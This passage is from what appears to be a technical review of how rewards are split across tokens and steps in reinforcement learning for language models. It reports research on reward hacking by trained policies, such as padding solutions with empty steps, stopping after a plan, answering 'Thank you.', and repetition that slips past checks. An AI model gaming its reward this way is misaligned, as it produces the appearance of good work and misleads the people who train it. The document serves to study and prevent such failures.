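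Several rewards may concentrate on the same tokens and produce very large updates. To limit this, a cap shrinks the deviations from an even spread whenever their mean square over a training batch exceeds that of the evenly spread advantages. The method also raises $\beta$ gradually from 0 over the first ten training steps.

The targeting is only partial because every token keeps at least half of the credit it would get from an even split. In the database task, about 80% of a reward's relevance falls on 26% to 29% of the tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no cap, those tokens get about 54% of the credit.

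The weights average one, like those in S2T-RLHF, whose weights can reverse an update. MRTPO mostly avoids this problem because its relevance scores compare predictions that depend on the text before a token. The two exceptions are the error message, which depends on the finished query, and $\bar q_k$, which depends on later tokens.

### Results against an even spread

MRTPO and GDPO calculate the same advantage for each reward and differ only in how they spread it over the tokens. The table gives average accuracy over several tests, with three training runs per method for database queries and five for instruction following.

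| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 65.37 | 67.32 | 68.60 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.93 | 71.55 | 73.15 |
| Instructions, Qwen3 4B | 61.12 | 61.37 | 62.54 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | 56.54 | 56.67 | 57.36 |

MRTPO's lead on database queries with the 7B model is large compared with the variation between runs. Its lead with the 3B model is less certain, because GDPO's average had a standard deviation of 1.66 points. MRTPO did worse on some individual tests. On BIRD, a set of database questions, the 3B model scored 46.26 with MRTPO and 47.13 with GDPO. On MulDimIF, which tests whether responses satisfy several constraints, the Qwen2.5 model scored 53.50 with MRTPO, 55.33 with GDPO and 55.19 with GRPO.

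Zhai and colleagues argue that the gain grows with the number of rewards, because spreading them evenly then puts more unrelated credit on each token. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, an instruction-following test, after training with five to thirteen constraints per prompt. But those were the largest gains in a set of tests, and the average gains for instruction following were 1.2 and 0.7 points. The average gains for database queries were larger, at 1.3 and 1.6 points, with only three rewards.

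With two rewards, targeting mainly made training faster. The task was to choose a software function and fill in its arguments, and the format reward depended on a few tags. After ten training steps, the 1.5B policy used the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and 2% with GDPO. By the end of training, the two methods had similar accuracy. MRTPO scored 80.05% and GDPO 79.30% on one group of tests, and MRTPO scored 68.66% and GDPO 67.05% on the other.

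Zhai and colleagues also randomly shuffled the weights within each response, a control that the main comparisons of SCAR, RED and similar methods lacked. On database queries with the 7B model, shuffling lowered average accuracy from 73.15 to 71.03, slightly below GDPO's 71.55. The gain in this experiment therefore depended on which tokens got the credit, not just on weighting tokens unequally. A version that used one relevance profile for all the rewards scored 72.56, so most of the gain came from finding tokens that mattered to any of the rewards, and the rest from giving each reward its own profile.

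Stronger targeting didn't consistently help. On database queries, with a single run at each setting, the average was 73.59 for a $\beta$ of 0.25, 73.36 for 0.5 and 72.82 for 0.75. On instruction following, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gave the best average. The extra passes made each training step 10% to 20% longer. The method also needs a verifier whose information makes sense as text and changes the policy's predictions, so it can't be used with a reward for length.

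### Checking sentences against a corpus

Factual claims are harder to check than tags or queries, and training requires many checks. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculate that 100 updates would take 24,000 verifier evaluations, with three questions per update, 16 responses per question and five sentences per response. Their method, CorVer, replaces the usual neural verifier with word counts from Wikipedia.

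CorVer uses a small model to extract a subject and an object from each sentence, and an index to count how often their words occur near each other. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 for counts from 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. The reward is also 0 if CorVer can't find a usable pair. CorVer adds this reward to those for the right answer and format, which apply to every token in the response.

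The counts are a rough guide to truth. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with counts of at least 20. CorVer discards the relation between the subject and the object, so it would probably give a positive reward to the false sentence "Apollo 11 lifted off from Texas". Many passages mention Apollo 11 and Texas together, mostly because mission control was in Texas.

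CorVer's sentence rewards are nearly additive because each depends on a pair of names from one sentence and not on the surrounding text. A false sentence therefore gets the same reward whether or not the next sentence corrects it. Each sentence's reward goes only to its own tokens, so earlier tokens are not rewarded or penalized for their effect on later sentences.

Fan and colleagues compared CorVer with four other methods that train for factual accuracy, using four models and five sets of questions. CorVer was the most accurate in 17 of the 20 combinations. The strongest competitor, FSPO, uses a neural verifier to judge sentences. Averaged over two Qwen3 models, CorVer reached 35.45% accuracy after 1 hour 49 minutes of training, while FSPO reached 31.97% after about ten hours. These comparisons don't isolate the value of scoring sentences separately, because CorVer also rewards right answers.

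For one 3B model, Fan and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the answers. After training, the share of the model's factual claims that had support rose from 83.73% to 84.98%. The model had learned to add supported claims, but the number of unsupported claims per response stayed at about 0.25.

### Marking the wrong steps

In mathematics, a verifier can easily check the final answer, but finding the first bad step takes more work. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with 70 or 72 billion parameters to list the wrong steps in a solution, given the correct answer. In the main experiments, the model makes four such lists for each solution, and a vote among them determines which steps to penalise.

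Each token's reward is

$$R_t = C\,r - P\,m_t$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step and 0 otherwise. With the preferred settings of $C=2$ and $P=1$, tokens in a successful solution get 2, or 1 if their step is wrong. Tokens in a failed solution get 0 or −1. The method then subtracts the average token reward in the group and divides by the standard deviation.

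With majority voting, CAPO brought Qwen2.5 7B to an average of 34.8% on four mathematical tests, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. About half of the difference came from AIME, where CAPO's lead was roughly two of the 30 problems. Accuracy on general reasoning tests was nearly the same, at 40.8% for CAPO and 41.0% for GRPO.

Penalizing wrong steps too heavily made the final answers less accurate. Xie and colleagues varied the penalty $P$ for a 1.5-billion-parameter model while keeping $C=2$. Average accuracy on three mathematical tests was 29.3% with $P=0.1$, 30.2% with $P=1$, 29.5% with $P=2$ and 26.2% with $P=5$. GRPO without step penalties scored 28.8%. With $P=5$, the responses grew longer and the average token reward rose, while accuracy fell. The policy learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps that didn't solve the problem.

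The averaging helps explain this. Suppose half of all tokens belong to successful solutions and 30% belong to wrong steps. With $P=1$, the average token reward is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, so a correct step in a failed solution is 0.7 below average and becomes less likely. With $P=5$, the average is −0.5, so the same step is 0.5 above average and becomes more likely. The policy then learns to add correct but useless steps, even if the model that marks the steps has found every error.

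### Translation errors as penalties

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested targeted penalties in translation, in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They used xCOMET, a model that predicts where a translation has errors and how severe they are, and had to choose a reward for each severity. The table gives their English-to-French results on COMET22, an automatic measure of translation quality.

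| Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

The first row follows MQM and is the only one that gives correct words no reward, so it is a targeted decomposition of the total penalty. But it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on example translations, which scored 86.01.

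Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of the third row to its gradual changes in reward. But the fourth row, which uses the same numbers in reverse with negative signs, brought no gain. The third row also differs in that it amounts to a bonus of 8 for every word, minus penalties of 4, 6 and 7 for the three severities of error. Without discounting, a correct ten-word translation earns a total of 80, while a twelve-word translation with two minor errors earns 88. The best reward in these experiments therefore rewarded length as well as penalizing errors.

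Human judges found less difference between word rewards and a single reward than the automatic measures did. The two methods scored about the same on 200 older test sentences. On newer material with more long passages, word rewards scored 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, with larger gains on longer texts.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google later combined the two kinds of reward. Scores for whole translations applied to every token, while scores for errors and unnatural phrases applied to the tokens where they occurred. Professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in the 27B TranslateGemma model than in Gemma 3, its starting point, for seven of ten language pairs. Two pairs were about level, and Japanese-to-English got worse because the new model mistranslated more names. Training also included new translation examples and several other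 rewards, so these results don't show how much scoring errors at their locations helped.

### Where a fault appears and what caused it

A token can be relevant to a reward because it contains a fault or because it caused a later one. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong table in its reasoning and then queries that table. The query causes the database error, but the policy made the mistake earlier, in its reasoning. Penalising only the query would leave that reasoning unchanged.

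MRTPO often assigns relevance to the earlier decision. When the policy had to choose a software function, most of the relevance for correctness fell on the reasoning in which it made the choice. Function names and punctuation got a share of the relevance only about a fifth as large as their share of the tokens. This is probably because once the policy has named a function in its reasoning, it will write that name whether or not it has seen the reference answer. Zhai and colleagues also measured relevance for satisfied instructions whose verifiers check a known part of the response. That part made up 10% to 12% of the tokens and got 28% to 33% of the relevance, so most of the relevance fell elsewhere.

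The replay can also locate omissions, which human annotators found hard to mark. For example, if a response lacks a required opening quotation mark, the relevance moves to the first token, where the quotation mark should have been.

However, relevance doesn't show whether a token is right or wrong. Suppose the policy writes a query with the right table, which it was unsure about, and the wrong column. Seeing the reference query would change its predictions for both, so both get a larger share of the penalty, even though the table is correct. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for models that answer questions about images. The method concentrates positive credit on tokens that depend on both the image and the question, but spreads penalties evenly so that every part of a bad response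 is penalized.

CAPO instructs the marking model not to count a step as wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong conclusion. If step 2 contains an arithmetic error and steps 3 to 6 apply its result correctly, only step 2 gets the penalty.

A step can cause a later error without being wrong itself. Suppose a policy has a 70% chance of solving a problem before it chooses a valid but difficult method, and a 40% chance afterwards. It then makes an arithmetic slip that lowers the chance to 5%. A model that marks wrong steps would penalise only the slip. If each step were instead credited with the change in the chance of success, estimated by sampling many endings, the choice of method would get −0.30 and the slip −0.35. These credits are more useful for training because they also teach the policy to choose easier methods.

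Another way to make the reward for earlier text reflect its effect on later text is to add the rewards of later tokens to each token's own. *PAMT* (2026) does this for translation models that reason before they answer. In its example, four reasoning tokens have rewards of 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2, and the response as a whole has a reward of 0.8. Each token gets 0.8 plus its own reward and those of the later reasoning tokens, for totals of 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0. The second token gets less than the fourth, although their own rewards are equal, because its total includes the third token's −0.3.

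*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that penalising only a model's final output can also change the reasoning that leads to it.

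## Reported failures and the practice of large training runs

Once every chunk has a score, training needs a rule for combining the scores, and a policy can exploit that rule even if every score is right. If the scores are added and each acceptable sentence gets +0.1, a response of 20 sentences gets twice the reward of a response of 10, whether or not the reader needed the extra ten. Averaging the scores removes the incentive to add sentences but creates an incentive to cut weaker ones. If a response has two sentences that score 0.9 and 0.5, its average is 0.7, and deleting the weaker sentence raises the average to 0.9.

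| Rule | Sentences scoring 0.9 and 0.5 | After adding a sentence that scores 0.1 | After deleting the 0.5 sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The table assumes that a sentence keeps its score when the sentences around it change. But if the deleted sentence was the warning about liver disease, the remaining claim that the medicine is safe should lose most of its score of 0.9.

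When a policy learns to pad or cut its responses, there are three possible causes: the scorer gives useless text too much credit, the combining rule rewards length or brevity, or a chunk's value really does depend on the rest of the response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists symptoms that researchers commonly report, including reasoning that never solves the problem, solutions with too few steps, meaningless repetition, and correct answers reached through faulty logic.

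### Empty steps that still earn a reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with PPO. One version received a reward only for a correct final answer, and its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. Another version's reward also included the sum of a process reward model's scores for its steps. Its accuracy was 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data and fell further in later passes.

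The second policy had learned to write many short steps that did nothing. In one solution to a question about a number sequence, the step "Understand pattern" scored 0.98. Later steps consisting of a single word or an emoji scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole solution earned 146.42. In the main experiments a correct answer earned 5, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 each would earn slightly more.

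A score of 0.12 may be accurate, since the process reward model estimates the probability that the solution so far is sound, and 0.12 means that it probably isn't. Summing the scores turns this low score into a small positive reward. The training labels make the problem worse, because a step counted as correct if at least one of eight sampled continuations reached the right answer. Each label therefore describes the prospects of the whole solution so far, and summing the scores counts those prospects repeatedly, as summing Q-values does. Restating a harmless step leaves the prospects unchanged, so the copy also gets a high score.

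Gao and colleagues then kept the scorer and changed only the rule. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can never add to the reward. Their Delta method gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, so the process rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, however many steps follow. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Summing the scores had therefore caused most of the collapse. But even the best version beat the plain answer reward by less than one point, so the process scores helped little even after the collapse was fixed.

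Simpler remedies worked less well. A fixed charge per step fails whenever a useless step scores more than the charge. Dividing the total by the number of steps fails if the policy repeats its best sentence. For example, steps that score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98 average 0.86, and ten more copies of the last one bring the average to 0.95. When Gao and colleagues built solutions with repeated text to test these remedies, both could give the repetitive version a higher reward than the reference solution. Normalising the scores, as in DeepSeekMath, only delayed the damage: accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. (CAPO's policy also padded its solutions with useless steps when the penalty for wrong ones was too heavy.)

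### Crediting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a faster collapse with a process reward model trained on human labels of whether each reasoning step was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed process rewards, training broke down at step 25, even when the policy also got rewards for correct answers. By step 80, its average accuracy on five mathematical tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

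This policy learned to describe a plan and then stop. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the scorer gave high scores to three planning steps and negative scores to the incorrect calculations that followed. Those judgments were reasonable, but summing them made planning more likely and calculating less likely. The failure came partly from summing the scores, which is a bad rule, and partly from the fact that a plan is of little use unless a solution follows it.

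Their remedy is to value a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. To fit this into ordinary training code, they rescale each step's score $r_i$:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ places nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, steps scoring 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 get rescaled rewards of about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. These total 0.20, close to the lowest score, whereas the original scores sum to 1.9. Adding more good steps therefore doesn't raise the total much.

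The rescaled rewards are almost a targeted decomposition of the minimum, with the worst step as the named chunk. But the minimum, the rule that stopped the early collapse, is far from additive, and it makes a step's value depend more on the other steps than a sum does. Suppose correct steps score 1, wrong steps score −1, and a solution has two wrong steps. Correcting either one alone leaves the minimum at −1, and correcting both raises it to 1, so the interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

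| Training of Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Average on five tests | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer rewards only | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Process rewards with the minimum | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Both, with answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 82.5% |

Policies trained with process rewards also learned faster, matching the answer-only policy's MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. The combined version's four-point lead is less certain than it looks, because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a small competition test, and because the scores are from the best checkpoint of each run. On the other four tests, the three trained versions each averaged between 45% and 46%.

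The minimum rule didn't prevent exploitation permanently. With process rewards alone, the policy eventually began to answer problems with "Thank you." or with nothing. This happened at step 270 in the run shown, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every experiment of this type. They attribute it to the scorer, which reads from left to right and so gives a polite phrase a good score without taking into account that nothing follows. The minimum rule also contributes, because deleting a step can never lower the minimum of the remaining scores, so a response isn't penalized for leaving out the solution. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the behaviour.

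Another failure came purely from arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, a solution whose rewards total 0.6 ends up with 0.3 if it has three steps and zero if it has six. The policy learned to write its whole solution as a single, very long step.

Checking only final answers isn't fully safe either. In a run with Qwen2.5 7B and doubled process rewards, some long, highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Treating repetitive responses as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

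The comparison between the sum and the minimum is good evidence about the rule, since both versions used the same scorer. It doesn't show that the minimum is the best rule, because Cheng and colleagues' main experiments don't include Clip and Delta, which also limit the reward a long solution can get. It also doesn't show how much of the remaining trouble comes from the scorer, which had an F1 score of only 57.5 out of 100 at locating the first error on ProcessBench.

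Separating scorer errors from context dependence requires a different test. Zhang treats process reward models as proxies until someone calibrates them against interventions or sampled continuations. Sampling many continuations, as VinePPO does, could measure a step's effect. If the measured effect differs from the score, the scorer is wrong. If the measured effect changes when an earlier step changes, the effect does depend on context, and a more accurate scorer would have to reflect that.

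### Paying only for new progress

A step that repeats earlier work would earn nothing if the reward covered only new progress. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this idea to shorten the reasoning of models that write far more than they need. Their method, SWAP, cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and computes $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to the correct answer after step $k$. The progress reward is

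$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big)$$

Suppose the log-probability is −3 before any reasoning and −2, −2.5, −2 and −0.5 after four successive steps. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1.5. The third step only returns the log-probability to its value before the second step, so it gets no reward. A rule that rewarded every rise and ignored every fall would give it 0.5, and the policy could get that reward repeatedly by raising a doubt and then settling it.

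The progress rewards add up to the best log-probability reached minus the starting one, so padding can't increase them without limit. But they don't fully decompose the final result. If a fifth step led the policy away from the right answer and $\ell$ fell back to −3, the total would still be 2.5. SWAP guards against this by combining the step rewards with an ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer and using the step rewards only in responses that get the answer right.

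SWAP also penalises length. The target is the median length of the correct responses to the same problem, and a response twice that length gets a penalty of 1. The method divides the penalty among the steps, giving the largest shares to those that raised the log-probability least. Each token then gets the combined rewards of its own step and all later steps.

The ablations used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and five mathematical tests.

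| Version | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Answer reward with a length penalty on the whole response | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards only | 45.4% | 4,004 |
| Both rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Both rewards, fixed penalty for every step | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Both rewards, length penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
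| Full SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Step rewards alone left the model less accurate than it was before training. The reward rule is a more likely cause than a separate scorer, because the policy itself supplies the probabilities and the correct answer is known. The rule rewards the model for getting close to the answer at some point, even if it doesn't finish with that answer. Adding the answer reward raised accuracy by several points.

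The last two rows isolate the effect of targeting the length penalty. Accuracy was the same, but the targeted version's responses were 25% shorter. The fixed penalty shows the effect of the deletion incentive. It produced the shortest responses, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell to 25.2%, below the untrained model's 26.7% and SWAP's 33.9%. A heavier weight on the step rewards caused a similar drop in accuracy on the hardest tests, presumably because the policy started to drop reasoning that it needed. Shortening the steps from 350 tokens to 150 lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 83.6%, perhaps because a short stretch of useful reasoning often brings no visible progress by itself.

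### Token weights that carry little information

Token weights, which spread a response's advantage unevenly as in MRTPO, can also come from simpler signals in the policy. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) examines three: how improbable a token was, how much the policy's uncertainty fell after it, and how far its probability has moved from that of the starting model. Each token's weight is its signal divided by the total for the response, so the weights add up to 1.

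He argues that these signals can degenerate under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing the original model and training a small add-on. The add-on changes the output only slightly, so a token's improbability mostly reflects the original model, and the differences from the starting model may be tiny for every token. Dividing each signal by the total then hides how small the signals are. Two tokens with signals of 0.001 and 0.0001 get 91% and 9% of the weight, just as they would with signals of 1 and 0.1. If the code first adds 0.01 to each signal to avoid dividing by zero, they get 52% and 48%. So the same negligible signals can give either highly concentrated or nearly uniform weights.

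In his experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on MATH problems, all three signals concentrated the weight on a small share of tokens. By a standard measure of concentration, the effective number of tokens was 5% to 7% of the response, or about 26 to 37 out of 500. His alternative, ARCA, weights each token by how much the add-on changes the model's internal representation at that position. Its effective share at the same LoRA rank was 33%.

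The better-spread weights did not give better answers. Uniform credit had the highest accuracy, at 62.0%, followed by credit based on the fall in uncertainty at 60.0%, ARCA at 59.0%, credit based on the change in probability at 56.5% and credit based on improbability at 52.0%. With 200 test problems and only one run per method, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so most of these gaps could be chance. With four attempts per problem, ARCA solved 68.0% and uniform credit 67.5%.

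The weakness here lies in the scorer and is made worse by the normalisation; it has nothing to do with interactions between chunks. None of the signals measures whether a token helped, and neither does ARCA's, which shows where training has changed the model, whether for better or worse. The experiment also can't show that LoRA caused the concentration, because every run used LoRA. Improbability may be just as uneven under full training, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. Lafuente-Mercado usefully cautions that a failure of token weighting under LoRA may be little evidence of how the same method performs with a fully trainable model.

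### What DeepSeek disclosed

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one of the best-documented large reasoning runs in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained the first model in the series, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using GRPO with programmed rewards for a correct answer and the right format, and no learned reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why the developers gave up on process reward models early in the project. They found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline.

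These objections concern the choice of chunks and the quality of the scorer more than the mathematics of splitting the reward. "Inevitably" is a stronger claim than the smaller experiments support, because changing the rule stopped their early collapses. But those experiments lasted only a few hundred steps, while R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 and used about 101,000 GPU-hours. An exploit that takes 270 steps to appear would emerge more than halfway through a 500-step run, but very early in an 8,000-step run. The work of retraining the scorer whenever the policy finds a new exploit also grows with the length of the run.

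Rewards for whole responses can fail in the same way if a learned model supplies them. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a run in which the reward from a helpfulness model kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces, a programming competition. R1-Zero's rewards were programmed rather than learned, so its success doesn't show that whole-response credit is better than chunk credit when both depend on a learned model.

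DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, because its models tended to mix languages while reasoning. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without this reward. Adding the reward kept consistency stable but made coding slightly worse. Language mixing is a clear example of a fault that depends on context, since a Chinese sentence is out of place only if the rest of the response is in English.

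Developers' choices have also changed. Gao and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath used normalised process rewards, and that the later Qwen2.5-Math models trained with a reward model that estimated whether the whole solution was correct.

### Qwen's case for the whole response as the unit

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes a more general argument for working with whole responses and introduces GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Training usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, so the policy soon differs from the version that generated them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to keep the update from growing too large.

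GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8, GRPO applies each ratio to its own token, while GSPO multiplies every token's update by about 1.007. As *Thinkquel* (2025) restates the reasoning, the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which is the entire response. Token ratios are also noisy, and over a long response the noise can make training unstable.

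The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response changed after a single update. A token's probability can then jump for reasons unrelated to its quality. The team had previously dealt with this by recording which experts the old policy used and making the new policy use the same ones when computing the ratios.

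GSPO changes the correction for outdated data, not the assignment of credit, because GRPO already gives every token the same advantage. Its argument also depends on the reward belonging to the whole response. If each chunk had a reliable reward of its own, the same principle would favour correcting and clipping by chunk. *HISPO* (2026), which cuts responses into segments by entropy, criticises GSPO for treating a whole reasoning trace as one unit.

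Why GSPO helps is also disputed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training with and without the response-level ratio as a multiplier, with response-level clipping in both cases. On mathematical problems with the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two learning curves mostly overlap. The gain may therefore come from clipping whole responses, which limits how far the policy moves in one update. Other researchers have adopted GSPO for its stability. *ACLArena* (2026), for example, uses it at every stage of training agents on a sequence of tasks.

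Some developers do use local rewards. Google used them to train TranslateGemma, although errors in translation are easier to locate than errors in open-ended reasoning.

Reports on large training runs are weak evidence about methods they don't mention. Developers disclose only part of their recipes and rarely publish controlled comparisons at full scale. If a report doesn't mention chunk rewards, the developers may have tried them without success, never tried them, found the gain too small to be worthwhile, or kept the method private. DeepSeek did explicitly report a failure, but only with the process reward models it had early in one project.

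### Token signals without a divided reward

Distillation also gives a policy a separate signal for each token, without dividing a reward. The policy learns to imitate another model's text or its next-token probabilities, so every token has a target. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's responses and compared it with a model of the same size trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0%. The gap doesn't measure the benefit of token-level targets, because the distilled model also learned from a much larger and stronger model.

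Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger model. Hübotter and colleagues present a version called SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The policy first writes an answer and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message or a correct solution. The same policy then rereads its answer with the feedback in the prompt, which changes the probabilities it gives to each token. Training pulls the original predictions towards the informed ones. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), which builds on SDPO, writes the quantity to minimise as

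$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot\mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where training treats the second distribution as fixed.

In an example with Qwen3 8B, the policy had written code that used a "set", which doesn't preserve the order of its elements. After feedback that didn't contain a solution, the policy gave "set" a lower probability and favoured "dict", which does preserve order. If the probability of "set" fell from 0.6 to 0.1 and that of "dict" rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability would be −1.79 and +0.98. The signal therefore indicates both where the error is and what could replace it.

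MRTPO replays a finished response in a similar way, but it uses the differences only to decide where an existing reward should go. In SDPO the differences are the training signal and don't have to add up to any reward, so the method needs neither an additive reward nor a rule for combining scores. It does need feedback that the policy can interpret, because a policy that misinterprets an error message will train itself on the wrong correction.

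SDPO can also miss the effect of an early choice on later text. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that the full gradient of SDPO's objective has one part that changes the prediction at the current token and another that changes how often the policy reaches each later situation. SDPO keeps only the first part, so it has the same weakness as training each chunk on its own reward. The paper proves that training can settle on a worse policy even in a two-step problem.
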